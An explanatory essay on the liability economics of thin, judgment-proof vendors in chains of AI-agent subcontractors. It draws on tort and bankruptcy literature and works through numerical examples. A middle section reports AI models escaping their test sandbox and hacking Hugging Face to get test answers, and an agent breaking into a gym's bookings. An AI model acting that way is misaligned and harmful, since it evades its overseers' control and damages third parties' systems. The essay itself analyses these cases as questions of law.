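# Judgment-proof and disposable vendors of AI agents

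## What a judgment-proof vendor is, and why buyers rely on liability

A vendor is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court would award against it. Examples include a bankrupt builder and a new company with almost no money. A vendor is disposable when its owner can abandon it and start another at little cost. Since the early 1980s, economists have written about wrongdoers who cannot pay. The subject has come back because AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, now do work that firms used to buy from other firms, and may hire further agents to help. The buyer at the top of such a chain usually cannot watch the work, so it relies on the right to sue.

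Suppose a firm hires a vendor to move its billing records to a new system. The vendor hires a subcontractor to convert the records, and that subcontractor hires another to check the converted figures. The second subcontractor is a company run by AI agents, with total assets of $40,000. If its check misses a fault, the buyer could undercharge its customers by $1 million before anyone notices. The buyer has a contract only with the vendor and may never have heard of the two subcontractors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, describes market hubs where such chains could form. Agents and people would bid for advertised tasks, and an agent's whole task might be to find and hire others, so the second subcontractor could be hired without any person choosing it.

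### How liability is meant to work

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It compensates the injured. If the buyer wins $1 million in court and collects it, the buyer has lost only some time and legal fees to the undercharging. Because a vendor can anticipate having to pay, liability also gives it a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. A buyer who cannot watch the work relies mostly on this incentive, which operates whether or not the buyer is paying attention.

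Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, write the total cost of accidents as x + l(x), where x is what the vendor spends on precaution and l(x) is the expected loss, the size of the loss times its probability. Each extra dollar of precaution reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the total is smallest when one more dollar of precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. A vendor that must pay for every loss it causes, and has the money to do so, bears both costs. The level of precaution that is cheapest for the vendor is therefore also cheapest for the vendor and buyer together.

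Suppose, using invented figures, that the check on the billing records fails 3 times in 100, and a $5,000 human review would reduce that to 1 in 100. The review cuts the expected loss from $30,000 to $10,000, so a vendor that would have to pay the whole $1 million buys it without prompting. A further review would cost $15,000 and reduce the risk to 1 in 200, cutting the expected loss by only another $5,000. The same vendor is right to skip that review because it costs more than it saves.

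Courts apply one of two main standards. Under strict liability, a vendor pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the legal standard, and even a careless vendor can avoid paying by showing that the loss would have happened anyway. A vendor with $1 million to lose buys the $5,000 review under either rule. If a loss happens despite the review, the vendor bears it under strict liability and the buyer bears it under negligence. For AI, negligence looks more likely to apply. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show what was wrong with a company's testing, monitoring or safeguards while the industry is still working out what good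 practice is.

Most vendors are companies, so their owners usually have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they put into the company. If a company with $40,000 owes $1 million, its creditors can take the $40,000 but not the owner's house. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) stress in *How to Count AIs* that limited liability "does not mean no liability", since several existing doctrines can make owners liable for harm their company does.

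A vendor may escape paying for harm because it has too few assets or because nobody brings it to court. The first kind of vendor is called judgment-proof, and the second is called a disappearing defendant. Writers had long used the two terms as synonyms, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish them because the amounts paid differ. A judgment-proof company pays for harm only up to the value of its assets, so a company with $40,000 in assets pays in full for a $30,000 error but pays only 4% of a $1 million one. A rich vendor that victims can trace one time in four pays, on average, a quarter of the harm in either case. The usual remedy for disappearing defendants is punitive damages, which are awards above the actual harm. Quadrupling the award restores the rich vendor's incentive to avoid harm, but quadrupling a $1 million claim against the company with $40,000 has no effect because the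 original claim already exceeds its assets.

A vendor can escape a lawsuit without hiding, often because the claim is too small to be worth a lawyer or the legal deadline for suing has passed. Axios reports a case from Australia in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took somebody else's spot. The person who lost the spot would probably not go to court over it.

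### The case that this is ordinary outsourcing

Buyers relied on vendors whose work they did not see well before AI agents arrived. A company that hires an accounting firm does not watch the accountants work, and it has probably never met the people who run their servers. It hires the firm anyway, and this usually works out. On this view, a chain of AI-run vendors is one more supply chain. The buyer cannot see inside it, but each vendor knows it will pay for mistakes and so has its own reason to monitor the vendor below it.

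*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), first circulated as *Responsible AI Agents*, provides much of the support for this position. It treats commerce at a distance as an old problem that institutions already manage. Financing an export sale takes at least nine steps, from the contract through several banks and shippers to delivery and payment, and any of them can go wrong. World trade still reached $25 trillion in 2022, partly because of the letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents the right documents. The International Chamber of Commerce has standardised these letters since 1933. Credit cards and platforms that protect both buyers and sellers play a similar role in online shopping. Desai and Riedl see no reason why these arrangements should not cover purchases by AI agents, and they think scholars who warn of agents making uncontrolled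 purchases have overlooked them.

Desai and Riedl also reject the idea that software is a new kind of party to a deal. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl do not want software to become a legal person, because it could then be used to shield companies from liability.

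Axios describes lawsuits that make companies pay for harm as possibly one of the strongest incentives to prevent it, since they reward testing before release. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents going wrong, summarises legal scholars who reach a similar conclusion through product liability, which covers defective designs, and unjust enrichment, which makes a company hand over profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. Courts may be able to find fault even when nobody can see why an AI system did what it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

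Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is less confident. He doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the standard ways of managing a human agent, will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at enormous speed and scale. Desai and Riedl concede part of this: software does not fear financial or criminal penalties as a person does, so they look to technical limits and better training to control it. But the outsourcing argument only requires the firm to respond to the threat of liability, as a haulage firm does when it decides how much to spend on maintaining its lorries. Kolt's doubts do apply to how well a firm can control the agents it deploys. If a firm cannot control them however much it spends, the threat of liability will not make it careful.

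The argument depends on there being someone who can be found and can pay the claim. Desai and Riedl's own examples rely on this more than they acknowledge. In the export sale, a bank stands behind the purchaser. In the other example, one of the two men ordered a pair of DVDs from a third-party seller on Amazon in 2009, and they never arrived. He mainly feared that a rogue seller now had his credit card, but an Amazon representative reassured him that the company never passes a customer's card to the seller. In both cases, a large, well-known intermediary stands between the customer and a stranger. Without Amazon, the DVD buyer would have had a missing parcel and only a seller in another state to pursue.

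The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, starts from a similar assumption. A business that deals with an agent has to judge whether the person behind the agent can pay, and if the agent conceals who that person is, the agent becomes liable on the contract too. A buyer can check whether its first vendor can pay, but it can hardly do so for a company three links down the chain of vendors that won an automated auction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes contracts for such markets that would impose penalties for breach automatically, without a court, but an automatic penalty can collect only the assets the vendor has made accessible.

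According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), AI legal services often come from early-stage companies with limited funds, whose potential liability can far exceed their assets. The paper calls this a classic judgment-proof problem and cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a party unable to pay in full disregards any liability beyond its assets.

### A defendant that is easy to find

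Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. After a break-in there in July 2026, a claimant would at first have had no clear defendant, though a very convenient one was later found. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Although the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had called in outside forensic specialists, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. As of 20 July, it had not publicly attributed the attack to anyone, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

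A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been taking an internal test of hacking skill with some safeguards switched off. They found an unknown flaw in the software that linked their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them.

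From then on, the defendant's identity and ability to pay were not in doubt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. He asked it for the full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

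On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, asked a California court to bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, points to a California law, signed in 2025, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general also sued, on 16 November, asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from those he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

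Even with OpenAI as the defendant, the law is unsettled, which weakens the outsourcing argument. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that no one could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company unprompted, and neither lawsuit, as reported, seeks compensation for Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI has a great deal to lose, and in its July statement it announced strict new controls on its infrastructure and accepted that they would slow its research. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this came from fear of lawsuits, and how much from embarrassment or from engineers who would have done it anyway.

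Hugging Face's logs showed a swarm of short-lived computing environments steered through public services, and OpenAI admitted to the intrusion five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's own security team had spotted the activity. If the same intrusion had come from the second subcontractor in the billing example, a company with $40,000, there would probably have been no such team, and the owner would have had little reason to come forward. Nobody would have asked that company for $100 million of computing power, because it couldn't have paid for it.

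A subcontractor in a commercial chain is easier to trace than an intruder, because whoever hired it presumably has an invoice, or at least the account to which the money went. For the billing error, then, collecting the money is perhaps a bigger worry than finding the defendant, unless the owner has closed the company by the time the buyer discovers the loss. A buyer that traces the fault, sues the second subcontractor and wins everything it asks for will collect at most $40,000, and its lawyers may well have cost more than that. The buyer bears the other $960,000 unless the law holds someone higher up the chain liable for a company they hired.

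## How a lack of assets changes a vendor's care and its price

The owner of the second subcontractor knows in advance that the company will never pay the $960,000 that the buyer cannot collect, so the shortfall affects the owner's decisions before anything goes wrong. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell modelled how this changes behaviour, and nearly all the early theory uses his model. Summers had analysed a simpler version in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), leaving out insurance and assuming that wrongdoers care only about average outcomes.

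### Care under strict liability

Let x be what the vendor spends on care, p(x) the chance that its work fails, and L the buyer's loss if it does. The total cost, care plus expected loss, is now

x + p(x)L.

The cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L, is smallest where 1 + p′(x)L = 0. Here p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of failure changes as care rises, and it is negative. Shavell calls this level of care efficient and writes it x*.

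Now suppose the vendor has assets of y, which is less than L. If its work fails, it pays y and no more, so it minimises

x + p(x)y

and stops where 1 + p′(x)y = 0. At that level of care another dollar would save the vendor one dollar but would cut the total expected loss by L/y dollars. For a company with $40,000 facing a $1 million loss, L/y is 25. The company turns down a dollar of testing that would have prevented $25 of expected loss, and from its own point of view it is right to.

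In this illustrative example, a vendor can spend any amount x on care, unlike in the billing example, where human review was all or nothing. The chance of failure is p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), and a failure causes a loss of L = 1,000, with x and L in thousands of dollars. A vendor that takes no care fails 10% of the time. The total expected cost is x + 100/(1 + x), which is smallest at x = 9, so efficient care costs $9,000 and the chance of failure is 1%. The company with $40,000 can lose only that amount, so it minimises x + 4/(1 + x). It spends $1,000 on care and fails 5% of the time.

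For other vendors with no more than $1 million, care in this example is √(y/10) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Vendor's assets | Care it buys | Chance of failure | Vendor's expected cost | Buyer's expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | 5% | $3,000 | $48,000 |
| $160,000 | $3,000 | 2.5% | $7,000 | $21,000 |
| $250,000 | $4,000 | 2% | $9,000 | $15,000 |
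| $1,000,000 | $9,000 | 1% | $19,000 | $0 |

The first half of Shavell's Proposition 1 describes this pattern in general. Under strict liability, a vendor with very few assets takes no care, and above some level of assets its care rises with its assets. In this example, most of the waste occurs where assets are lowest. The last two columns add up to $51,000 for the company with $40,000 in assets and $24,000 for the one with $250,000, against a minimum of $19,000. A vendor may therefore behave tolerably well with assets far below the full loss. How far below depends on the shape of p(x), which nobody knows for a real AI-run vendor.

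A liability cap in a contract can have the same effect as a lack of assets. Providers of AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*. If a rich provider's terms cap damages at $40,000 and a court upholds them, it stands to lose the same amount as the thin company and spends the same $1,000 on care.

### Why negligence helps, and when it stops helping

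If the legal standard under negligence is efficient care, complying costs a vendor $9,000 and frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability the same spending would only make a payment less likely. A vendor that ignores the standard faces the same total as under strict liability, which is care plus expected damages. The table gives that total as $9,000 for a vendor with assets of $250,000, so that vendor is indifferent between complying and not complying. Any vendor with more assets complies, and its care jumps from about $4,000 to $9,000. Vendors with less act exactly as they would under strict liability. Full care therefore begins at a level of assets lower than the loss, which is the second half of Proposition 1.

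Since negligence looks like the more likely standard for AI, this helps buyers whose vendors have a few hundred thousand dollars. It doesn't help the buyer in the billing example, because the $40,000 company can meet the standard for $9,000 or ignore it for $3,000.

A less demanding standard would lead that company to take more care. If the court required only $3,000 of care, complying would cost no more than being negligent, and the chance of failure would fall from 5% to 2.5%. *Disappearing defendants versus judgment-proof injurers* (2008), the published version of Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's paper, includes an analysis of where best to set the standard. To apply this idea, a court would have to expect less of poorer defendants, which is hard to justify to the person they harmed.

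The advantage of negligence also depends on whether courts accept the defence that the loss would have happened anyway. The vendor with $250,000 that spends $4,000 on care fails 2% of the time, while a careful vendor would fail 1% of the time, so half of its failures would have happened even with proper care. If it can prove which half, its expected damages fall from $5,000 to $2,500. Its total cost is then $6,500, so it is no longer worth spending $9,000 to meet the standard.

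Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this happens at every level of assets below the full loss. A vendor complies only if x* is no more than [p(x) − p(x*)]y + x, where x is the care it would otherwise take. Adding p(x*)y to both sides shows that the vendor complies only if its strict-liability cost is no higher at x* than at x. But the vendor chose x to minimize that cost, so x* always costs it more. It therefore takes full care only once its assets reach $1 million, not $250,000, and negligence does no better than strict liability. How often this happens in practice depends on what can be proved. A vendor whose agents leave no readable record might struggle to show that a fault was unavoidable, which would move the outcome back towards Shavell's.

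### A vendor that may never face a claim

Everything so far assumes that the buyer finds the vendor and sues it every time. If the chance of this is q, the vendor minimises x + q·p(x)·y, so its care depends on the product of q and y. With y = 40 and q = 0.25, the product is 10, the level at which a vendor stops spending on care. The company that spent $1,000 on care now spends nothing, and its work fails 10% of the time. The buyer's expected loss on the job is $100,000, and it can expect to recover $1,000 of that.

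A vendor's behavior here depends only on the amount it would pay if found, multiplied by the chance that the buyer finds it. A vendor with $40,000 that the buyer always finds therefore behaves just like one with $160,000 that the buyer finds a quarter of the time, or a fully solvent one that the buyer finds one time in 25. This let early writers treat a lack of assets and the chance of not being found as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that the two are equivalent only when care affects the chance of failure and does not use up the vendor's assets.

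If the buyer finds the vendor only one time in four, the remedy is to quadruple damages, but this fails even against some vendors that could pay an ordinary award in full. A vendor with exactly $1 million that faces a $4 million award can lose only its $1 million, and only one time in four, so it still spends only $4,000 on care. A vendor that is hard to find must therefore have more assets than one that is easy to find before punitive damages can deter it.

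Legal costs also reduce the care a vendor takes. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, assume that a losing defendant pays its own lawyers before the victim gets anything. If a trial costs each side $20,000, the company with $40,000 has $20,000 left after paying its lawyers, which is only enough to cover the buyer's legal costs. The buyer gains nothing by suing, and a vendor that knows this takes no care, even if it is easy to find.

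They also find that a vendor just above that level can spend enough on care to bring its remaining assets down to the point where nobody will sue. In the example, a company with $43,000 would do best to spend $3,000 on care for this reason alone, while one with $44,000 would find the tactic too expensive and go back to spending about $1,100. Few real vendors seem likely to protect themselves by testing more, because an owner who wants the company to hold less money can pay it out as a dividend and keep it, subject to the law on emptying a company that owes damages.

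### When care comes out of the vendor's own assets

Shavell assumes that taking care does not reduce what the vendor could later pay in damages. This assumption fits a driver paying attention to the road better than it fits an AI-run vendor, because much of the vendor's care consists of testing and computing time, which it buys with money that could otherwise go to damages. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call Shavell's version a two-pocket model and the alternative, in which spending on care leaves less for damages, a one-pocket model.

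If a vendor with assets y spends x of them on care, it has only y − x left to lose, so it minimises x + p(x)(y − x), where p(x) is the probability that the work fails. An extra dollar of care costs the vendor only 1 − p(x), because it would have lost that dollar anyway if the work failed. T. R. Beard pointed this out in 1990, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about developers of the most advanced AI, describes the discount as a subsidy to care. But spending on care also leaves the vendor with less to protect, so preventing a failure is worth less to it.

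For the company with $40,000, the two effects almost cancel. At $1,000 of care, the next dollar effectively costs 95 cents and saves 97.5 cents, so the company spends slightly more, about $1,020. Under negligence (leaving aside the causation defence), the assets at which a company starts to take full care rise from $250,000 to about $254,000.

Beard's result attracted attention because it implies that a judgment-proof party can take *too much* care. This can happen when its assets are close to the size of the loss, because it then has nearly the full incentive to be careful and also gets the discount. In the example, only vendors with between about $999,000 and $1,009,000 overspend, by $50 at most. The discount equals the chance of failure, so it can matter only where failure is common. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also show that the discount can be outweighed. If the chance of failure falls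 more than proportionally as care rises, a poor vendor may take less care when care and damages are paid from the same funds than when they are paid from separate ones.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, but less when care costs only effort. The one-pocket version of the causation argument can explain this reversal, because a negligent vendor pays damages less often than a strictly liable one and so gets the discount less often. For the company with $40,000, the difference is about $10 of care. *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* (Friehe and Tabbach, 2014) lets a vendor choose both kinds of care at once and finds that spending on care can exceed the ideal under either rule.

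*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) raises a more basic objection, that the discount depends on owners behaving irrationally. The discount exists only because spare money sits in the company, where a claimant could take it. Owners who expect that a failure would bankrupt the company have no reason to leave spare money there. They take profits out as they arrive, so a dollar spent on care is one they could have kept, and it costs them the full dollar. The paper also shows that the discount shrinks as owners revise their decisions more often, and vanishes if they can do so continuously. An AI-run company that pays its owner daily and sets its level of testing job by job would be close to that limit. Shavell's simpler model probably describes such a company better, even though the company does spend money on care.

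Some precautions limit the size of a loss. For example, a vendor converting billing records could work in small batches, so that a fault affects only a few customers before somebody notices. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that a vendor takes either full care of this kind or none. If a failure would take all the vendor's assets, reducing the loss saves the vendor nothing unless the loss becomes less than those assets.

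Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a fault is fixed at 2.5% and the loss is 1,000/(1 + x), where both the loss and x, the spending on care, are in thousands of dollars. Efficient care costs $4,000 and cuts the loss from $1 million to $200,000. A vendor that takes this care and pays for the damage has an expected cost of $9,000. A vendor with $300,000 could pay the $200,000 in full, but it takes no care, because a 2.5% chance of losing all its assets has an expected cost of only $7,500. Under strict liability, only vendors with at least $360,000 take care. Negligence does help here, whatever courts decide about causation, because it lowers that threshold to $160,000. The $40,000 company is below both thresholds, so it does not use batches.

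### Jobs that cost more than they are worth

A vendor also decides which jobs to take. In the main example, careful work and the remaining failures cost $19,000, so a job is worth doing only if its value, after ordinary costs such as wages and computing, exceeds that amount. Under strict liability, the company with $40,000 expects to bear $3,000, so if it considered only its own costs, it would accept any job worth more than that. It would take a job worth $10,000 even though care and expected losses would total $51,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because it can lose only its own assets of $100 million.

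A negligence rule does not solve this problem, even when vendors are solvent. A careful vendor pays $9,000 for care and the victim bears the remaining $10,000 of expected loss, so the vendor may take on work worth less than the $19,000 total.

In Shavell's model the victims, like the utility's neighbours, did not choose the risk and cannot affect it. A buyer of billing work is a customer, so it can refuse to pay for a job that will cost it more than it gains. Whether it will refuse depends on what it knows about the vendor.

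### What the buyer pays in the end

If competition keeps each vendor's price down to its costs, and ordinary costs are the same for everyone, the company with $40,000 can charge $16,000 less than the solvent one under strict liability. Half of the gap arises because it spends $1,000 on care instead of $9,000, and half because it expects to pay $2,000 in compensation instead of $10,000.

The buyer has to add the losses it will not recover to the vendor's price. With the thin company, these losses average $48,000 a job, so the real price is $51,000 above ordinary costs. With the solvent vendor, it is $19,000 above them. A buyer who knows this would pay up to $48,000 more to hire the solvent vendor, but under competition that vendor charges only $16,000 more.

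In *Products Liability*, an encyclopedia entry on harm from defective products, Geistfeld (1997) defines the "full price" as the purchase price plus the buyer's own expected loss. If buyers are perfectly informed, sellers compete to minimize the full price, so they take efficient care whether or not the law makes them liable. A monopolist also takes efficient care, because it earns more by charging a higher price for a safe product than by selling a dangerous one.

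On this reasoning, even the company with $40,000 in assets could do the job well. A buyer who could see the company's care would pay it to spend $9,000 on care. The price would be $9,400 and the buyer's expected unpaid loss $9,600, again totaling $19,000. An informed buyer therefore needs to see either the vendor's care or its assets, and must rely on the assets if it cannot watch the work.

Car buyers seem to pay less when a manufacturer is in financial trouble. Hortaçsu, Matvos and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Affected by Durable Goods Makers' Financial Distress?*, studied used cars sold at auction between 2006 and 2008, when several manufacturers were in trouble. As a manufacturer's finances worsened, the prices of its cars fell, and they fell most for cars with a long life ahead of them, including those still under warranty. The published version, *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress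 in Durable Goods Industries* (2013), measured distress by the price of credit default swaps, which investors buy as protection against a company's failure to pay its debts. Buyers also risked losing access to spare parts and maintenance, so the fall in price is not purely a discount for unpayable claims, but it is still good evidence that buyers will pay more for solvency when they can see it. However, these manufacturers were among the most closely watched companies in the world, and buyers have no credit default swap prices by which to judge a subcontractor with $40,000.

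A buyer who can see neither a vendor's care nor its assets is much worse off. Geistfeld compares this situation to the market for "lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and sellers have no reason to supply the good ones. Suppose the job is worth $40,000 to the buyer after ordinary costs, and every vendor charges the solvent vendor's $19,000. The buyer gains $21,000 from hiring a solvent vendor and loses $27,000, on average, from hiring a thin one. If more than about 44% of vendors are thin, the buyer does better to hire no one. Each thin vendor makes $16,000 a job above its costs, which should attract more thin vendors.

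Experience corrects this slowly. About 60% of buyers that use the thin company ten times will see no failure, and they might reasonably conclude that they have found a bargain. The cheap vendor really is cheaper for a buyer whose own insurance covers the loss at a premium that doesn't depend on which vendors it hires, so that buyer has little reason to look harder.

A buyer cannot tell how much of a low bid comes from efficiency and how much from the vendor having few assets to lose. If all vendors had the same ordinary costs, a bid only $3,000 above them would be a warning, because no solvent vendor could work for that price. But ordinary costs differ, and a company run by AI agents may be cheap because it employs nobody. Geistfeld explains that when every seller can pay for the harm it causes, an uninformed buyer can just choose the lowest price, because that price already includes the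 cost of failures. This is dangerous once vendors with few assets can bid, since an automated auction that takes the lowest offer will pick the $40,000 company, which fails five times as often.

A guarantee helps buyers identify a good vendor only if it costs a bad vendor more than a good one. Geistfeld describes a theory in which sellers of safe products offer full warranties, sellers of unsafe ones cannot afford to match them, and buyers infer which products are safe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) applies a related idea to AI. Once AI makes persuasive expert work almost free to produce, buyers can no longer identify a good vendor by how good its work looks, but they can still do so by its promise to pay if the work turns out badly. However, the company with $40,000 can sign a $1 million guarantee as readily as a solvent vendor, and more cheaply, because the guarantee adds nothing to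 the $2,000 it already expects to pay under strict liability.

In a chain, the first subcontractor, rather than the buyer, often chooses the second. If the first subcontractor is solvent and liable for whatever the second fails to pay, hiring a thin company exposes it to the same $48,000 expected loss the buyer would face, so it pays the extra $16,000 for a solvent one. If it has only $40,000 itself, a failure by the second can cost it no more than that. At a 5% chance of failure, its expected loss is $2,000, so it saves $14,000 on average by hiring the thin company. The outsourcing argument depends on each vendor monitoring the one below it, but a thin vendor has little reason to do so and may prefer a subcontractor as thin as itself.

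Competition can fill the market with underfunded companies. Van 't Veld and colleagues model an industry whose accidents harm outsiders, so customers have no reason to pay extra for a firm that could cover the damage. Buyers who cannot see their vendors' assets behave in much the same way. In the model, if large firms have no cost advantage in production or accident prevention, imposing liability leaves only the smallest, underfunded firms in business. They can undercut everyone else because they don't pay for all the harm they cause.

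The result reverses if size improves safety enough. Suppose that, at the same safety spending per unit of output, a firm twice as large has no more accidents in total than a small one. The large firm can then spread the cost of each accident over more sales, which outweighs what the small firm saves by going bankrupt, so liability favours large firms whatever the size of the accidents. Preventing faults in AI work may work partly this way, since a vendor can write a set of tests once and run it on every later job. But to avoid having more failures in total, a vendor that does twice as many jobs would have to halve its failure rate without spending more on each job, which would be difficult to achieve with a set of tests.

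## How firms have used thin and short-lived companies

A claimant can collect damages only from property the defendant owns, so a prosperous business can leave a claimant with as little as a small, new one can. Suppose the owner of the subcontractor with $40,000 also has $500,000 worth of computers and software. The buyer, who lost $1 million, can recover up to $540,000 if the company that checks the billing records owns this equipment, but only $40,000 if a sister company owns it and leases it to that company, which can then do the same work as before.

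In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that American businesses were learning to make themselves judgment-proof so cheaply that liability would soon stop working. He compared the economy to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot. Computers had cut the cost of keeping the records needed to separate a company's assets from its risks. He thought that once a few large firms took advantage of this, competition would push the others to follow.

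### How a business puts its assets out of reach

Large companies usually divide their business among several legal entities. LoPucki cites a trucking business split into three companies, one that hired the drivers, one that owned the trucks and one that owned the land. The National Labor Relations Board obtained an order for back pay against the company that hired the drivers, and in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to enforce it against the other two. Courts can disregard such divisions, a step lawyers call veil piercing, but they rarely if ever do so only because a company has too little money.

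A company that owns valuable assets can sell them and lease them back. LoPucki imagined Exxon doing this with everything it owned and paying the proceeds to its shareholders, so that it could keep operating but the victims of a spill would have nothing to collect. Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), replied that the sale alone does not shield the company, because it receives cash worth as much as the assets it sold, and claimants can take that cash. The money is out of their reach only after the company pays it to shareholders. A company that sells $10 million of assets could also owe up to $3.5 million in federal tax if most of that is gain.

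Small businesses more often rely on secured debt, which gives a lender the right to be paid first from particular assets. If a company owns equipment worth $100 and owes a secured lender $120, someone who wins damages and forces a sale gets nothing, because the lender takes all the proceeds. Claimants who understand this often give up without trying, and the company stays in business.

New York's taxi owners combined secured debt with separate companies. In the 1990s a medallion, the licence to run a cab, was worth about $275,000. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that little remained for accident victims, and that large fleets split themselves into companies with two or three medallions each. Most cabs carried only minimal insurance. Many victims were bystanders, and an earlier draft of the paper (Che and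 Spier, 2005) describes what two of them collected. Edward Shalala, left permanently disabled by a 1992 accident, was awarded $3.2 million by a jury but settled for $132,000. Thomas Armstrong, a blind pencil seller, got $10,000 of a million-dollar award. Public anger led the city to raise fines and insurance requirements.

Owners can also leave debts behind by moving the business to a new company. In the version LoPucki describes, a creditor forces a sale of the old company's property, and a new company set up by the same owners buys it, while the debts stay with the old company. The price can be very low, since the owners are often the only people who know enough about the property to bid. In one case, a property that fetched $325 at a tax sale soon resold for $39,500. In another variant, the secured lender buys the property and passes it to the new company by prior agreement. A St. Louis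 bankruptcy lawyer told LoPucki that about 80% of distressed businesses with assets under $3 million ended this way. That figure is one practitioner's guess, and the lawyer's explanation was that formal reorganisation costs too much for a small business, not that owners were dodging victims. Whatever the owners' motive, a victim with an unpaid claim can't collect from the new company unless the law of successor liability makes it pay the old one's debts.

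### Why owners borrow more than they need

Che and Spier find that the effect of secured debt on care depends on how much the owner borrows. In their example, the owner of a taxi business borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the cab will earn $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm.

If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get $200. The lender runs no risk and so charges no interest. The owner keeps $200 if there is no accident, for an average of $180. If victims ranked ahead of the lender, they would take all $500 after an accident. The lender would then demand $333 instead of $300, to make up for losing everything when there is an accident. The owner would keep only $167 if there were no accident, for an average of $150. Securing the loan therefore moves an average of $30 from victims to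 the owner, reducing the victims' expected recovery from $50 to $20.

Now suppose the owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% with effort equivalent to spending $18. With the secured loan, the owner has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worthwhile. With victims ranked first, the owner has only $167 to lose, so the effort saves $16.70 on average and isn't worthwhile. For a loan of a given size, the owner therefore takes more care when the debt is secured, because the lower interest leaves the owner with more to lose.

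In practice, though, the owner also chooses the size of the loan. An owner who borrows $500, secured on both the medallion and the earnings, can spend or hide the extra $200 and then has nothing left to lose and no reason to take care. Che and Spier conclude that lenders should rank ahead of victims only up to a limit, $300 in this example. They find this better than making the lender pay victims whatever the owner cannot. That lender would demand $389, which would leave the owner with $111 at stake and again no reason to take care.

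The victims in this model are strangers to the business. A buyer with an ordinary contract claim also ranks behind secured lenders, but it can ask about the vendor's assets and debts before it signs. It needs to ask about both, since a vendor with $500,000 of equipment and $500,000 of secured loans may be no better able to pay than one with no assets.

### Whether large companies shed their assets

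LoPucki noted that unsecured creditors, a group that includes most people with claims for damages, received something in 20% of US bankruptcy liquidations in 1976 but in only 5% in 1991–92. He also cited the growth in selling streams of future income to investors, which he thought was the most powerful new method of becoming judgment-proof. The share of consumer debt that lenders had sold in this way rose from 10.5% to 15.5% between 1990 and 1993.

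White, in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), called LoPucki's story "fictional". He tested it against Compustat, which holds the accounts of almost all American public companies. If firms were making themselves judgment-proof, secured debt should have been rising, assets shrinking relative to liabilities, and insurance disappearing, because a company with nothing to lose has little reason to buy insurance. As Schwarcz summarises the results, secured debt was not growing as a share of assets, and the number of companies with a lot of it was falling. The median company's assets stayed close to 1.75 times its liabilities. Insurance hardly changed between 1981 and 1995.

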